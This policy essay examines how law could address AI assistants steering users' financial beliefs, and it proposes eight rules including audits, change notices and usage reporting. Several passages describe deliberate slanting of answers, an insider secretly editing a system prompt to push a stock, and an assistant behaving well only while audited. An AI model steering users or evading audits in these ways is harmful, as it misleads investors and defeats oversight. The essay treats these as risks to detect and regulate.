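Two older cases about commodity trading suggest when free-speech law might protect an AI assistant's operator from having to register. In *Taucher v. Born* (1999), a federal judge ruled that the government could not make publishers of impersonal trading advice register, even though some of them sold software. A year later, in *CFTC v. Vartuli*, an appeals court allowed a registration requirement for a seller that told customers to follow its program's buy and sell signals without using their own judgment.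 On this reasoning, an operator's free-speech defence weakens as its assistant moves from discussing trades to directing them.

In July 2023 the SEC proposed a rule that dealt directly with steering. Brokers and advisers would have had to look for conflicts of interest in the predictive technology they used with investors, then eliminate or neutralise any that put the firm's interests first. Disclosure alone would not have been enough. Critics complained that the rule's definition of technology could include a spreadsheet, and the SEC withdrew the proposal in June 2025 along with 13 others. The rule would have applied only to registered brokers and advisers, so it would not have covered ChatGPT.

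### The European Union

The EU has more laws that mention AI, but none fits this problem well. Since 2 February 2025, Article 5 of the AI Act has banned systems that use purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques to distort people's decisions in ways likely to cause significant harm. The ban does not cover honest errors, though it might cover deliberately slanted answers. Even then, the harm would be hard to call significant if each user lost a few euros.

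Since 2 August 2026, Article 50 of the EU's AI Act has required operators to make sure people know when they are talking to an AI, unless this is obvious. ChatGPT's users already know this, and the article doesn't require anyone to tell them who benefits from the answer. The Act also has stricter rules for systems intended to influence votes, but a general-purpose assistant isn't intended for that. The EU has postponed these stricter rules from August 2026 to December 2027.

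The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, comes closer. It offers developers a voluntary way to show that they comply with the Act. Developers of the most capable models must assess four risks, including harmful manipulation. The code's definition of this risk includes strategically distorting the beliefs of large populations, particularly through long conversations in which people cannot detect the influence. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the whole code. xAI signed only the safety and security chapter, which contains this duty, and Meta refused to sign.

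The underlying legal duties began in August 2025, and the European Commission has been able to enforce them with fines since 2 August 2026. But developers carry out the assessments themselves, and the code is meant to address large-scale harm. A tilt of a few points towards one fund would probably not count as such harm.

The Digital Services Act relies more on outsiders. Once the Commission designates a platform or search engine with at least 45 million monthly EU users, the company must assess the service's effects on elections and public debate, pay for a yearly independent audit and give approved researchers access to data. xAI built Grok into X, which is a designated platform, and in January 2026 the Commission began investigating how X had handled the resulting risks. OpenAI reported about 120 million monthly EU users of ChatGPT's search feature for the six months to September 2025.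 But the Act covers search engines and services that spread users' content to the public, and an answer that a model writes for one person does not clearly fit either category.

The Market Abuse Regulation has a similar gap. It requires investment recommendations to be presented objectively if they are intended for the public or for distribution channels. An operator could argue that a private answer is intended for neither, even if a million users get the same one.

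### What Anthropic and OpenAI promise

The January 2026 version of Anthropic's constitution, which sets out how the company wants Claude to behave, says that all copies of a model make highly correlated choices, so consistent mistakes compound. It also warns that if Claude nudges people towards its views, it could affect society far more than one person doing the same. Anthropic therefore wants Claude to offer balanced perspectives, encourage independent thinking and express only as much confidence as the evidence supports. Claude should consider the harm its own conduct could do to Anthropic, but otherwise give the company's interests no special weight in its advice.

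OpenAI's equivalent, the Model Spec, forbids the assistant from steering users in pursuit of its own agenda, whether by manipulating them, hiding relevant facts or emphasizing facts selectively. On financial questions, the assistant should explain that it is no substitute for a licensed professional. When OpenAI announced advertising in ChatGPT in January 2026, it promised that advertisements would not influence the answers.

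These are sensible commitments, but each company can rewrite its own document, and a model may not behave as its developer intended. Outsiders also cannot check whether a particular change in the model's answers was accidental. The promises have some legal force in the United States, where the Federal Trade Commission can treat a broken promise to consumers as deception. Unfortunately, this puts companies that make promises at more legal risk than companies that make none.

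### Eight possible rules

A size threshold would suit AI assistants better than it suits influencers. Few companies run assistants with tens of millions of users, and those companies can count their users. The 45 million in the Digital Services Act, about a tenth of the EU's population, is one possible figure. The candidate rules differ in which harms they address:

| Rule | Honest error | Steering | Takeover | How to check compliance |
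|---|---|---|---|---|
| Disclaimers | Slightly | Slightly | Slightly | Read a sample of answers |
| Disclosure of the operator's interests | No | Partly | No | Ownership records and contracts |
| Ban on trading ahead of changes | No | Partly | Only by insiders | Trading records |
| Notice of changes | Partly | Yes | Partly | Compare notices with audits |
| Independent answer audits | Yes | Yes | Only if it lasts | Have another auditor repeat the test |
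| Stated uncertainty and opposing evidence | Yes | Slightly | No | Compare forecasts with outcomes |
| Incident reports | Partly | Rarely | Yes | Security logs and audits |
| Aggregate usage data | Yes | Partly | Partly | Inspect a sample of records |

### Disclaimers

A disclaimer costs operators almost nothing, but they may drop it if no rule requires it. Sharma, Alaa and Daneshjou found in 2025 that the share of AI answers to medical questions that included a disclaimer had fallen from 26% in 2022 to under 1%. A notice that chatbot users have no regulatory protection would correct the false belief that they do, which seems a good enough reason to require one.

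A fixed warning would do less for collective belief. In the earlier model, where people also listen to one another, suppose a warning halves the weight everyone gives the assistant, from 0.1 to 0.05. The assistant's influence weight falls from one-half to one-third, and a forecast that is 10 points too high leaves the public 3.3 points too high instead of 5. But the warning also appears on good answers, so people lose a third of the benefit of those too. Because the warning never changes, it can't help anyone decide which answers to doubt, and users will probably stop reading it.

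### Disclosure of the operator's interests

An operator could publish a register of its shareholdings and paid partnerships, and have the assistant disclose the connection whenever it discusses a company on the register. OpenAI's register would include the chipmaker AMD, which in October 2025 gave OpenAI the right to buy up to 160 million AMD shares for a cent each, in stages that depend partly on AMD's share price. Someone who asks ChatGPT to compare chipmakers might like to know this, though it isn't evidence that ChatGPT favours AMD.

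The register would cost little to keep, and American courts often let the government require factual, uncontroversial disclosures from businesses. The strongest objection is that the largest operators have an interest in almost everything. Alphabet, for example, sells advertising to many listed companies. Users would soon ignore a note on every answer, so a threshold would help, such as the 0.5% of share capital in the EU's rules. Listeners tend to discount conflicted advice too little, so the main benefit might come from operators avoiding interests they would be embarrassed to declare.

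Disclosing conflicts of interest does not correct an honest mistake that forecasters share, and it can make the resulting error larger. In the earlier example, 1,000 forecasters gave an assistant one-third of the weight, and their average was typically 3.3 points off. If the operator truthfully says that it has no stake in the answer, and this reassures the forecasters enough that they raise the weight to one-half, their average will typically be 5 points off.

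### A ban on trading ahead of changes

This rule would stop an operator and its staff from trading a security when they know that a coming change will affect what the assistant says about it. A similar rule bars American brokers from adjusting their holdings based on advance knowledge of their own research reports.

Existing fraud law covers an operator's employees better than the operator itself. In the 1980s R. Foster Winans, a *Wall Street Journal* columnist, told two brokers the contents of forthcoming columns, and their trades made about $690,000. In 1987 the Supreme Court upheld fraud convictions in the case because the contents were the newspaper's confidential property. An operator that trades on its own plans is not taking anyone else's property, so prosecutors would need a different argument.

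Investigators could compare trading records with the dates of updates. They would not have to prove that the answers moved the price or that anyone meant to mislead users. The rule would not restrict speech. It would cost little except at companies with large investment arms, which would have to keep their investors and AI developers apart.

Proving what the operator knew would be the hard part. Assistants change often, and operators can rarely predict how an update will alter answers about a particular share. If the ban applies only to people who know the effect of an update, operators have a reason not to find out what it is. The ban would therefore work better if operators also had to test updates before release.

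### Notice of changes

Many investors also rely on the same credit-rating agencies. Under EU law, an agency that plans a material change to its methods must publish the proposal and invite comments for a month. AI operators could have a similar duty to announce changes that affect financial or political answers. An operator that secretly tilted the answers would break the rule whatever its motive. Outsiders would also know when to look for new mistakes, and an unannounced change might be a sign that an intruder had made it.

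The duty to disclose could depend on a test. Before each release, the operator would put a fixed set of questions to the old and new versions and publish the results if any answer had shifted by more than, say, 3 percentage points. The duty should not depend on what the operator intended, since many of Grok's answers moved in a direction Musk didn't want. The test would add some computing cost and might delay releases.

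A month's notice would be a mistake in this case, because traders could buy whatever the assistant was about to recommend. The operator should publish the notice when it releases the update, so that everyone learns at once. Operators could also object that notices would help people manipulate the assistant. For instance, if the public knew the assistant had begun to rely more on a certain website, someone would plant false stories there. Notices should therefore describe how the answers changed and leave out the technical cause.

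### Independent answer audits

An audit examines the assistant's answers, so it can find a tilt whatever caused it. At one cent per answer, the roughly 20,000 answers needed to detect a 2-point tilt on one topic would cost only $200. Getting access is harder than paying for the answers, because auditors need earlier versions of the assistant and accounts with realistic histories. They may also need legal protection if the operator's terms of service forbid automated questioning.

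An operator might recognise an audit and behave well only while it lasts. Volkswagen programmed diesel cars to cut their emissions when they detected a laboratory test, and researchers exposed this by measuring the cars' emissions on the road. Someone auditing an AI assistant could similarly ask it questions through volunteers' accounts, as the Princeton researchers did before the midterm elections.

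The strongest objection to auditing an assistant's answers for bias is that someone has to decide what an unbiased answer is. An auditor can avoid this by comparing answers before and after an update, but that treats the old answers as correct. Otherwise the auditor must decide how often an assistant ought to recommend each company or party. It would be safer to publish the measurements and let readers debate what they mean. An auditor that the operator chooses and pays also has a reason to be lenient.

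### Stated uncertainty and opposing evidence

A rule could require assistants to say how confident they are and to give the best evidence against their answer. Unlike a standard disclaimer, a statement of confidence varies from answer to answer, so users can give more weight to good answers and less to doubtful ones. Of the eight rules, this is probably the most useful against honest error, because it also works before anyone has found the mistake.

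Regulators could check an assistant's stated probabilities against what happened. If it gives 100 unrelated events a 70% chance, about 70 should occur, though chance alone could easily produce anything from 61 to 79. To measure the rate to within 2 percentage points, a regulator would need about 2,000 such forecasts. Collecting that many is feasible for elections and company earnings but not for the return on shares over 20 years. Users would also have to read longer answers.

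A duty to present opposing evidence is much harder to defend. In 1974 the US Supreme Court struck down a Florida law that made newspapers print replies from candidates they had criticised. In 2024 the Court said the government may not force social-media platforms to rebalance the views in their feeds. It is unclear whether a chatbot's answers deserve the same protection. At an early stage of a lawsuit in May 2025, a federal judge in Florida declined to treat a chatbot's output as speech.

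Officials would also have to decide which questions have two reasonable sides, and their decisions could make rival assistants more alike. If an official rule caused every assistant to make the same error, users would not be able to spot it by comparing their answers.

Governments may also want uniform answers for political reasons. China's 2023 rules on generative AI require content to uphold "core socialist values". In the United States, a July 2025 executive order directs federal agencies to buy only language models that meet its standard of ideological neutrality. Regulators could avoid most of this danger by scoring the accuracy of stated probabilities and not otherwise regulating what the assistant says.

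### Incident reports

Rusu said in October that major incident reporting should cover serious AI failures and near misses, according to EconoTimes. Mills suggests that regulators agree in advance who would do what if an AI failure hit many firms at once, then rehearse the plan. Both proposals are mainly about the financial system, so they might not cover a false answer from a public chatbot.

Current rules for AI developers are also too slow to protect a market. A California law signed in September 2025, which mostly covers physical harm and loss of control, gives them 15 days to report a critical safety incident. Companies that signed the EU code have five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach. The false Associated Press post of 2013 did its damage in two minutes. A report that arrives days after a takeover may help investigators, but not people who have already traded.

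The operator should therefore also have to correct the error with the people it misled. Unlike a newspaper, which doesn't know who read a false story, an operator usually has a record of which users received which answer, so it could send a correction to each user who received the wrong one. This would cost little and would partly make up for the lack of a public denial when answers are private.

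Operators might still hide embarrassing incidents, and an operator that deliberately steered its assistant would be unlikely to report it. Regulators could look for unreported incidents by comparing the reports they receive with audits and security logs. If the definition of an incident is too broad, operators will report every strange answer and the serious cases will be hard to find.

### Aggregate usage data

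Outsiders cannot see how many people ask an assistant about the same share. Mills wants the FCA to monitor how far consumers rely on AI, and weekly reports from the operator would help. For each widely held share, these could give the number of users who asked about it and the proportion of answers that favoured buying. Regulators could then check whether retail trading followed. A sudden rise in recommendations for an obscure company might also be a sign of steering or a takeover.

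Disclosure rules would need to protect privacy, since people tell chatbots things they would not tell a broker. Totals rounded to the nearest thousand, with small groups left out, would reveal very little about any one person. In 2024 Anthropic described Clio, a system that uses AI to sort conversations into topics and gives analysts only grouped results, so producing such totals seems technically manageable.

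The totals would also be worth a lot of money. Anyone who knew on Friday that an assistant had told half a million people to buy a share could buy it before they did. Regulators would have to guard the figures as closely as unpublished inflation data. A government could extend the system to measure interest in a protest or an opposition politician, so the law should restrict it to financial topics.

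### An update that mildly favours one share

Suppose two million users a month ask an assistant to choose between two similar chipmakers, Alder and Birch. It used to recommend each company half the time, but after an update it recommends Alder 53% of the time, or 60,000 more times a month. If one in 20 of those extra recommendations leads a user to invest $2,000, about $6 million a month goes to Alder instead of Birch.

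The cause might be innocent, such as new training text that included many favourable articles about Alder. In that case the operator has no conflict to disclose, has made no suspicious trades and uses the same disclaimer as before the update. An auditor who put the question to the assistant about 4,350 times before the update and as many times after it would have an 80% chance of noticing the change. But 500 companies form 124,750 possible pairs, so nobody is likely to test this pair. It would be more practical to ask the assistant which shares look promising and count how often it names each company.

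An auditor who found the shift would still have to check the reasons the assistant gave, because Alder may have become the better investment. If the reasons were false, the operator could fix the problem and write to the users who had received the new answers. An order to return to 50% would make the advice worse if the reasons were true.

The operator might instead own $200 million of Alder shares and have chosen this version of the update because it favoured them. If the extra buying raises the price by 2%, the operator gains $4 million on paper. A register would reveal the holding. The ban on trading ahead would apply if the operator bought the shares while testing the update and investigators could show that it knew the results. It would not apply if the operator had owned the shares for years. In that case, the best evidence of intent would be the test results for the versions it rejected,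 so regulators should require operators to keep them.

An intruder would have less reason to be subtle. Suppose an engineer buys options on Alder, secretly edits the system prompt on Monday and removes the edit on Wednesday night. About 200,000 users ask the question in those three days, and the assistant recommends Alder to 80% of them. That produces the same 60,000 extra recommendations as a month of the mild tilt. A monthly audit would probably miss it, and the published prompt would look normal by Thursday. The operator would need a change log that its engineers could not edit, which investigators could compare with the options trades.
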